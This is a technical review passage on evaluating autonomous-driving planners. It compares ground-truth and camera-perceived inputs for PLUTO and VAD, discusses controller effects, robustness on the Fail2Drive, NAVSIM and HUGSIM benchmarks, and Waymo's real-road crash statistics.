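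The format of the input alone can make a large difference to a planner's driving score. Diffusion Planner describes every lane with 20 points, regardless of its length. This works on nuPlan, where only 5% of lanes are longer than 100 metres, but in Bench2Drive 22% are. On a 200-metre lane the points are more than 10 metres apart, so they show little of the bend just ahead of the car. Cropping each lane to the area around the ego vehicle raised the planner's driving score from 37.80 to 58.78, with ground-truth inputs in both cases.

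### Exchanging the inputs of PLUTO and VAD

PLUTO normally converts each road user and each piece of the map into a token. Its planning component combines these tokens with the candidate paths, proposes several trajectories and chooses the one it rates highest. To replace the true scene with a perceived one, the researchers borrowed the perception network of VAD, the camera-based agent from the earlier comparisons:

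1. VAD's network turns the camera images into a grid of features seen from above, using earlier frames as well as the current one.
2. A set of queries collects information from this grid. Each query is a list of 256 numbers that can come to represent one object, one piece of the map or one possible path.
3. A small layer shortens most of these lists to 128 numbers, the size that PLUTO's planning component uses.
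4. PLUTO's planning component learns to drive from these lists instead of from the encoded true scene.

The planner never receives a drawn map. The researchers also made the opposite swap, keeping VAD's planner and training it on encoded ground-truth data.

| Planning component | True inputs | Camera features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 64.74 | 61.37 | 3.37 |
| VAD | 48.76 | 44.31 | 4.45 |

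PLUTO's planner scores 16 or 17 points higher than VAD's with either kind of input. Changing the camera version of PLUTO step by step into VAD shows where this difference comes from. Removing the candidate paths lowered the score to 60.01, and then adopting VAD's method of handling other vehicles' motion lowered it to 58.39. The remaining design differences lowered it by another 14 points.

Three changes to VAD itself recovered most of those 14 points:

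- **Output format.** VAD predicts the step from each waypoint to the next and adds the steps up, so an error of one centimetre per step in the same direction becomes 30 centimetres after 30 steps. Predicting each position directly raised the score from 44.31 to 47.48.
- **Loss scale.** VAD plans one path for each of six navigation commands, but only the path for the current command can be right or wrong in training. The original calculation averaged the error over all six, which made it at least six times too small. Correcting this as well raised the score to 51.42.
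- **Filtering.** Many queries correspond to nothing in the scene. Ignoring those with a confidence below 0.5 raised the score from 47.48 to 50.53 without the loss correction, and to 56.38 with it.

Together these changes gained 12 points, almost three times the gain from true inputs. The cameras and the perception network stayed the same, although the filter does clean up the network's output before it reaches the planner. The researchers did not test the improved VAD with true inputs, so the results don't show whether true inputs become more valuable as the planner improves.

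### Are differences of three or four points real?

*Bench2Drive-Plan* gives a single score for each version and no results from repeated runs or retrained networks. The best guide to the likely variation is *PlanT 2.0*, which reports a standard deviation of 1.7 points across three trained networks for another privileged planner on the same routes. If PLUTO and VAD vary as much, the 95% margin on the difference between two single networks is

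±1.96 × √2 × 1.7 ≈ ±4.7

Each difference is within this margin, but both favour true inputs, and their average of 3.9 points exceeds its own margin of about 3.3. True inputs therefore probably help these planners a little, but are unlikely to help by more than seven or eight points.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumed variation. With the standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 that *LEAD* reports for most versions of TransFuser v6, each difference would be clear on its own, but weak planners may vary more than strong ones. Training three or more networks for each of the four combinations would give a far better answer.

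### What a weak planner can hide

PLUTO scores 65 out of 100 with perfect information and three points lower with camera features. Perception errors might lower the score much more if PLUTO made fewer planning mistakes.

Suppose a perception network misses a crucial object on one route in ten, and the car fails that route as a result. PLUTO's success rate would fall from 35.9% to 32.3%, a loss of 3.6 points. The success rate of PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert, would fall from 92.3% to 83.1%, a loss of 9.2 points. PLUTO would lose less with the same perception errors because it would have failed most of the affected routes anyway.

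The results for individual scenarios suggest that this happened. In the scenario where a pedestrian steps out from among parked cars, PLUTO had an average driving score of 50.0 over five routes. That is the score for hitting one pedestrian on an otherwise clean route, so PLUTO probably hit the pedestrian every time, although other combinations of results could give the same average. PLUTO had the pedestrian's position as input, so even a detector that missed the pedestrian completely would hardly have lowered this score.

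The weakness extends to emergency braking in general. PLUTO succeeded on 17 of the 60 routes that test it, or 28%, and the other four privileged planners succeeded on 8% to 23%. The six sensor-based agents listed beside them all did better, succeeding on 30% to 65%. Exact positions and speeds should be especially useful for emergency braking, so these planners or their controller must be using them poorly.

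*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which judges perception by a planner's reactions, warns that researchers should verify the planner first and that their results apply only to that planner. Results also depended on the planner in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with recorded traffic, where worse detections clearly hurt the rule-based planner but made little difference to Diffusion Planner.

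With true inputs, learned planners can do much better than PLUTO. PlanT 2.0 scores 92.4 on these routes, 28 points higher. Some of that lead may come from its training on about 500,000 samples of PDM-Lite's driving and its use of PDM-Lite's controller, rather than from its design.

### How the controller could narrow the gap

Every version in the exchange used the official Bench2Drive controller with the same settings. This keeps the comparison fair in one respect, but the controller could reduce the advantage of ground-truth inputs in at least three ways.

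It cuts the throttle whenever the car is moving faster than 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h. A car at that speed needs about 1.6 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, compared with 6.25 metres at twice the speed. Late or inaccurate detections therefore matter less than they would in normal traffic. Bench2Drive's driving score no longer penalises slow driving, so this doesn't directly lower the agents' scores.

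The controller also calculates its target speed from the plan's average speed. PLUTO plans eight seconds ahead with true inputs, but the camera versions plan only three. Suppose a car moving at 5 metres per second plans to stop within one second, wait two seconds for a pedestrian and then take two seconds to regain its speed. Over three seconds, the planned average is 0.8 metres per second, so the controller brakes almost to a halt. Over eight seconds, the average is 2.8 metres per second, so the car would keep rolling towards the pedestrian.

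If the controller used the whole eight-second plan, that may have weakened PLUTO's braking with true inputs and made the gap to the camera version look too small. It would also help explain why all five privileged planners, which plan eight seconds ahead, braked so poorly in emergencies. The two VAD versions share a planning component, so this problem is less likely to affect their comparison.

The steering override that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found could also narrow the gap. If an agent misjudged the route from its cameras, the override would steer it towards a target point on the true route. *Bench2Drive-Plan* does not mention the override when describing its controller, but it states that it used the official controller.

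The constant-speed agent, which steers only towards the target point, scored 48.57 on the ten development routes, close to the 48.76 that VAD scored with true inputs on all 220 routes. This suggests that VAD's planning component may be contributing little, but the comparison is rough because the route sets differ.

### How many collisions could fit into three points?

*Bench2Drive-Plan* reports only driving scores for the exchanged versions, with no success rates or infractions by type. Its appendices give success rates by skill and scores by scenario, but only for the five original planners.

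An average loss of 3.37 points per route is about 740 points over 220 routes. If the camera version finished as many routes as the original, that loss could come from 15 extra pedestrian collisions on otherwise clean routes, at 50 points each, or from 37 missed stop signs, at 20 points each. There could be even more collisions if the camera version completed more of the distance on other routes, or if it hit pedestrians on routes where it had already lost most of its points.

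*LEAD* is a real example of a small difference in driving score hiding many failures. Its best student scores only 1.6 points less than its privileged expert on Bench2Drive but fails about 22 more routes. The difference in score is probably small because failed routes still earn partial credit, and the student earned much more of it than the expert did. Nguyen and colleagues instead explain that an infraction near the end of a short route has little effect because the agent has already made most of its progress. But the penalty multiplies the score for the whole route, so a late infraction lowers the score as much as an early one unless it ends the drive.

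Reporting results by type can also show where true inputs help, which an overall score cannot. On NAVSIM, PLUTO scores 87.88 with true inputs, against 84.00 for the best of four sensor-based agents listed in *Bench2Drive-Plan*. PLUTO stays on the drivable area more often (97.3% against at most 92.8%) but is no better at avoiding at-fault collisions (97.4 against 97.9). These agents differ in more than their inputs, so this is not a controlled test.

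### Why training on perceived inputs helps

The small loss in the exchange is consistent with the collapse in performance of planners trained only on ground-truth maps. When a planner is trained on perceived inputs, its training examples include missing cars and misplaced lanes, paired with the expert's action. The planner can therefore learn which errors are common and how much weight to give a detection.

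Ju, Sun and colleagues (*Perception Imitation*, 2023) tested this kind of adaptation directly. They trained planners by trial and error on a ring road in CARLA's Town05, with other vehicles as obstacles. One planner learned from true boxes and another from the output of a LiDAR detector. Both then drove 500 test runs using only the detector's output. A third planner learned from an "imitator", a network that predicts the detector's boxes from the true scene, so the simulator doesn't have to generate sensor data. The table shows the average distance each planner drove before a collision.

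| Detector used in the test | Trained on true boxes | Trained on imitated detections | Trained on real detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 209 | 237 | 267 |
| PV-RCNN | 212 | 247 | 290 |
| CenterPoint | 217 | 271 | 273 |

Ju and colleagues found that planners trained on the detector's output drove 26% to 37% further than those trained on true boxes. But the errors in training have to resemble the detector's real ones. Planners trained with an older, less accurate imitator of the detector drove only about half as far as those trained on true boxes (104 to 124). The researchers suspect that these planners never learned to drive properly. Because the researchers did not test any planner with true boxes, their results show that training on the detector's output helps, but not how much of the loss remains.

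The *DriveAdapter* experiments suggest that a good deal can remain. Adapters raised Roach's driving score with perceived inputs from 8.9 to 61.7, but they had learned from Roach combined with hand-written safety rules, which scored 87.0 with true inputs. The gap to that stronger driver was still 25 points after adaptation, on longer routes than Bench2Drive's. (The rules acted directly on the driving in the true-input test, while the adapters had to learn their effect.)

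More accurate perception still helped after adaptation. Jia and colleagues trained a version with an extra output for planned paths on about ten times as much data, and its score rose from 65.9 to 71.9. They found that most of the gain came from recognising red lights better.

Retraining the planner can also hurt driving performance. When the researchers let Roach's own weights change along with the adapters, the score fell from 61.7 to 49.0. Route completion dropped from 92% to 73%, while the infraction penalty improved slightly. They think Roach, which had learned from tens of millions of steps of trial and error, lost some of its skill when it was retrained on a much smaller set of recordings.

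#### Do learned features contain more than a map?

Roach's adapters scored 34.8 with the predicted map alone and 61.7 when they also received the perception network's features, so features can carry information that a map leaves out. A drawn map usually marks a pedestrian as present or absent at each point, while a list of 256 numbers can also encode an object's apparent speed or the uncertainty in its position. PLUTO's camera version received such lists, while the planners whose performance collapsed received drawn maps.

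Images might contain useful cues that are missing from the ground-truth scene data. *Bench2Drive-Plan* tested this by giving each privileged planner a front-camera image in addition to its ground-truth inputs.

| Planner | Change on Bench2Drive (DS) | Change on NAVSIM (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | −2.14 | +1.61 |
| Diffusion Planner | −0.73 | +0.85 |
| InstructDriver | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| BEV-RGB | −2.80 | −1.19 |
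| BEV-Mask | +0.46 | +6.88 |

On Bench2Drive, the images brought no clear benefit, and all five changes are small enough to be noise. On NAVSIM, which uses real images, three planners improved, but only the weakest of them improved by much. Extra cues in the images therefore probably don't explain PLUTO's small loss. The test was weak, though, because a network condensed the whole image into a single feature vector before the planner used it, which could easily lose a distant pedestrian or a small traffic light. A better way of combining images with true data might give a different result.

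### The experiment that would separate the explanations

Adaptation, richer features, weak planning and help from the controller could each account for part of the small gap. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to train one copy of a strong planner on ground-truth inputs and another on perceived inputs, then test each copy on both kinds of input.

| | Tested on true inputs | Tested on perceived inputs |
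|---|---|---|
| **Trained on true inputs** | The planner's best case | The cost of errors it has never met |
| **Trained on perceived inputs** | Whether training on errors made it too cautious | The cost that remains after adaptation |

Suppose the scores in the top row were 95 and 40, and those in the bottom row 90 and 85. Unfamiliar errors would lower the score by 55 points, and training on them would recover 45, leaving a gap of 10. None of the studies described here reports all four scores for one planner. The Roach tests cover the top row, Ju and colleagues cover the right-hand column, and the PLUTO exchange compares the top left with the bottom right.

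PlanT 2.0 would be a good planner to use because it already scores above 90 with ground-truth inputs and represents road users as boxes, which a detector can also supply. According to *PlanT 2.0*, training takes about six hours on two consumer graphics cards. With a standard deviation of 1.7 points, five or six trained networks per condition would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of three points. Generating sensor data during the tests would take the most resources.

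The planner's training scenes should be ones that the perception network was not trained on. Ju and colleagues took this precaution because a detector may behave differently on data it was trained on, and a planner trained on unusually good detections would be unprepared for the test. Both copies of the planner would also need the same expert data, planning horizon and controller, and the controller should follow the planned path at normal traffic speeds.

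Removing hidden objects from the ground-truth input would separate the benefit of exact positions from the benefit of knowing about objects the sensors can't see. Training a copy of the planner on the perception network's internal features would show how much information the bounding boxes leave out.

The tests should include longer routes, because Bench2Drive can make perception-related improvements look small. For example, training TransFuser++ on the LEAD expert's data raised its score by 11.5 points on Longest6 v2 but only 1.4 on Bench2Drive. For every combination, researchers should publish each route's outcome and count collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and static objects separately.

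If a planner that scores above 90 still had a remaining gap of three or four points, and its collisions rose only slightly, the conclusion of *Bench2Drive-Plan* would hold for strong planners too. A gap of ten points or more would suggest that PLUTO and VAD were too weak to show how much perception errors harm driving.

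## How much do these scores say about driving outside the benchmark?

An agent that does well on familiar CARLA scenarios can fail when one detail changes. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned agents on familiar scenarios and on altered versions of them. Success rates fell by 23% on average. PlanT 2.0, which reads true positions from the simulator, had the largest drop, so better perception alone would not fix the problem.

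### Familiar scenarios with one thing changed

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes in Town 13, with an average length of 219 metres. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. The changed routes cover 17 new scenario classes. Fail2Drive shows the effect of unfamiliar events rather than unfamiliar streets, which the earlier tests covered by leaving Town 13 out of the training data.

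The table gives averages over three runs. The last row is PDM-Lite with extra rules for the new scenarios.

| Agent | Input | DS, familiar | DS, changed | SR, familiar | SR, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 24.7 | 24.5 | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 47.5 | 44.0 | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 53.0 | 51.2 | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 74.1 | 67.1 | 70.7% | 56.7% |
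| SimLingo | One camera | 82.6 | 71.7 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 83.3 | 75.4 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True state | 87.8 | 73.3 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Extended PDM-Lite | True state | 95.6 | 94.0 | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The driving score fell by only 9% on average, because failed routes still earn partial credit.

These driving scores probably include penalties for slow driving, because TCP and PDM-Lite have driving scores below their success rates, which can't happen under the current Bench2Drive protocol. The scores therefore aren't directly comparable with recent Bench2Drive scores.

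Gerstenecker and colleagues break the results down by type of change, using the harmonic mean of driving score (DS) and success rate (SR), which is 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR). The next table shows how much this mean changed for the four strongest learned agents.

| Type of change | Example | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviour needed | Trucks block the whole road | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% |
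| New obstacle to steer around | A building site without its warning sign | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% |
| New reason to brake | A deer crosses the road | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% |
| Distraction to ignore | A building site in the opposite lane | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% |

The agents handled a new reason to brake fairly well, but not situations that called for a new kind of behaviour. When pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases. Its written commentary often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

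The figures for new behaviour reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. In three of the four scenario classes of this type, the "familiar" route has no hazard, so the comparison is between an empty road and a blocked one. Even an agent trained on blocked roads might do worse on them than on empty ones.

### Planning fails even with true positions

PlanT 2.0 has no cameras, so camera errors can't explain its failures. Its score fell by 69.5% on the fully blocked roads, although it received the positions of the vehicles in its way. At one building site, its score dropped from perfect to zero when the cones were removed and only the large warning sign was left. These closed-loop results confirm what its developers had already seen in its plans.

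Sensor-based agents showed the same weakness. In one example, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed. In another test, a wall blocked the road, usually with a photograph of a street printed on it. All four agents' scores fell from near perfect to zero. The photograph may have misled the agents that use cameras, but it can't explain the failure of PlanT 2.0, which doesn't use camera images.

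Perception failed too. TransFuser++ sometimes drew no box around an unfamiliar obstacle that was clearly visible in its LiDAR data, and HiP-AD was more likely to recognise an animal if its legs looked human. But PlanT 2.0's results show that an agent's successes can fall by a third even without sensor errors.

PDM-Lite lost less than 2%, which shows that the changed routes can be solved. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended its rules to cover these scenarios, so the result doesn't show that hand-written rules generalise. Each class has about six pairs, so results for single scenarios are based on little driving. On the changed routes as a whole, TransFuser++ beat PlanT 2.0 by three percentage points, which is too small a gap to rank them.

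### Scoring a plan on real images

In NAVSIM, an agent plans four seconds of driving from real images instead of the artificial ones used in CARLA. It receives a command such as "left" and images from eight cameras, plus LiDAR data if it uses them, for the present moment and three earlier ones. NAVSIM then moves a simulated car along the planned path. The agent cannot revise its plan on the way, because NAVSIM has no images from places the real car never visited. The agent must therefore anticipate all four seconds of traffic at once, but it never has to recover from its own mistakes.

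NAVSIM calculates the score for each plan as

PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

NC checks for at-fault collisions. DAC is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and otherwise 1. TTC is 0 after a near miss. EP compares the car's progress with an estimate of how far it could safely have gone, and C measures comfort.

Suppose a car passes the pedestrian near the parked van without touching anyone, makes 90% of the possible progress and gives a comfortable ride. It scores 0.96 if it leaves enough room to pass the near-miss check and 0.54 if it doesn't.

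Most recorded driving is too easy to be a useful test. Dauner and colleagues report that a car that held its speed and heading scored 78.7 out of 100 on the unfiltered training data. They removed scenes where this baseline scored above 80, along with scenes where the human driver scored below 80, often because of labelling errors. On the remaining training scenes, the baseline scored 22.4 and the human 94.9.

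NAVSIM's original score did not cover red lights because faulty labels often made the human driver appear to run them. Version 2 added a traffic-light check.

### Rebuilding a street so the car can leave its path

*HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) runs closed-loop tests on streets reconstructed from recorded images. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as millions of soft-edged, coloured ellipsoids. A computer adjusts the ellipsoids until they reproduce the recorded images, and can then draw the street from other positions. A controller turns the agent's planned path into steering and acceleration, the simulated car moves, and HUGSIM renders the next images from the car's new position.

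The original cameras followed only one path, so views from other positions are harder to reconstruct. Lane markings can warp when seen from the next lane. Zhou and colleagues reduced this warping by forcing each small patch of road to be nearly flat. They also inserted cars that had been photographed from all sides, because the recordings often show only one side of a vehicle.

The rendered images still get worse as the car leaves the recorded path. On road surfaces from nuScenes, a measure of the difference between rendered and real images rose from 0.039 near the path to 0.196 away from it. This makes failures hard to interpret, because an agent may leave the path through its own mistake and then make a worse one because the images are poor.

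HUGSIM has more than 70 street sequences and 400 scenarios, ranging from easy ones with no traffic or replayed traffic to hard ones where other cars try to hit the ego vehicle. Zhou and colleagues tested UniAD, VAD and a camera-only version of TransFuser, and found that they could struggle even in the easy scenarios. The agents kept predicting free road ahead when there was none, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to training on recordings without collisions. This resembles the failures at blocked roads in Fail2Drive, so the weakness probably doesn't come only from CARLA's scenarios.

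### Does a NAVSIM score predict a Bench2Drive score?

NAVSIM takes much less computation than a closed-loop test, so it would be useful if its scores predicted closed-loop results. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 agents, eight of which had full results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. They calculated rank correlations, where 1 means two measures put the agents in the same order.

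| Open-loop measure | Agents | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM Score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 8 | 0.71 |
| Avoiding near misses | 8 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 8 | 0.45 |
| Average path error | 7 | −0.36 |

NAVSIM's combined score is clearly a better guide than path error, whose weak correlation could be due to chance. But the combined score's correlation of 0.90 is based on only eight agents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from the weakest agents, which both benchmarks rank in the same order. Among the five agents with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation falls to 0.60. NAVSIM can probably identify a poor design, but it is less reliable for choosing between two good ones.

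All eight agents scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little to rank, so the measure's low correlation doesn't show that avoiding collisions is unimportant. Still, Wang and colleagues found that progress multiplied by drivable-area compliance predicted the Bench2Drive order as well as the full score did. That formula ignores collisions, which is a reason not to treat the Bench2Drive ranking as a safety ranking.

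The published driving scores mostly come from single runs, and Wang and colleagues say scores can vary by about 5 points between runs. The agents also differ in their networks, sensors and training data. Neither benchmark takes place on a real road, so even a perfect correlation between the two would not show that either predicts real crashes.

### What simulated images and traffic leave out

Artificial images can make driving look harder or easier than it is. *REAP* (2026), a paper on automated parking, notes that CARLA's hand-modelled objects look noticeably unlike real ones, which makes it harder to transfer an agent to a real car. HUGSIM can blur pedestrians because it assumes that moving objects keep a rigid shape, so an agent that misses a pedestrian in HUGSIM might have seen the same person on a real road.

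CARLA can also be too easy, because it reuses a small set of objects and layouts. According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, pedestrians appear in its recent scenarios only when they matter. An agent could therefore learn to slow down for any pedestrian, which would be useless on a busy shopping street.

Researchers could separate rendering problems from driving problems by giving an agent a real image and a rendered one from the same position and comparing the plans it makes from each. This would work only near the recorded path, where real images exist.

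Simulated traffic also has limits. CARLA's vehicles follow programmed rules, NAVSIM's repeat their recorded movements, and HUGSIM's attacking vehicles choose the path that brings them closest to the ego vehicle's predicted position while avoiding other cars. Avoiding a crash with these attackers may show good reactions, but the results don't give a crash rate for ordinary traffic, and neither do results from Bench2Drive's staged hazards.

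Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for real-world robustness, and they do not claim that their results transfer to real roads. Calling it necessary seems too strong for agents in general. An agent trained only on real images could fail in CARLA because everything looks artificial, yet still drive well on a real street.

### What 271 million miles can show

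Road data avoids these problems because the images, traffic and injuries are real. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver through June 2026, about 13 million times the 33 kilometres in one run of Bench2Drive.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
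|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%, so the correction doesn't explain the reduction.

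In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, also reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The analysis was independent, but it relied on crash reports that companies such as Waymo write themselves. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it used 736 reports submitted to federal regulators between July 2021 and December 2024.

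Road data can also show how serious crashes are and who ran into whom, which CARLA's collision counts can't. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

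These results apply to Waymo's whole service, including remote staff who can advise a car in unusual situations. They don't cover freeways or heavy snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only roads that Waymo has already mapped. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says that even 271 million miles are too few to compare deaths alone reliably.

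None of this validates a CARLA driving score. Waymo does not appear to have published a Bench2Drive result, and the research agents tested on Bench2Drive have no comparable record on public roads. Without systems that have both a Bench2Drive score and a public-road record, nobody can say what crash rate a score of 95 corresponds to.

Staged tests can examine dangers that rarely occur on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Staged tests can also repeat an encounter with a pedestrian at 5, 6 and 7 metres, or check new software before it carries passengers. Waymo's road statistics combine many software versions, so they are weaker evidence about the latest one.

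A large mileage total can also hide a specific weakness. Suppose a situation occurs once every 10 million miles and a car has an injury crash every time. Over 271 million miles, this would add 27 injury crashes, or 0.10 per million miles, about the size of the statistical uncertainty in Waymo's injury rate. Ten staged runs of that situation would expose the problem, if testers had thought to include it.
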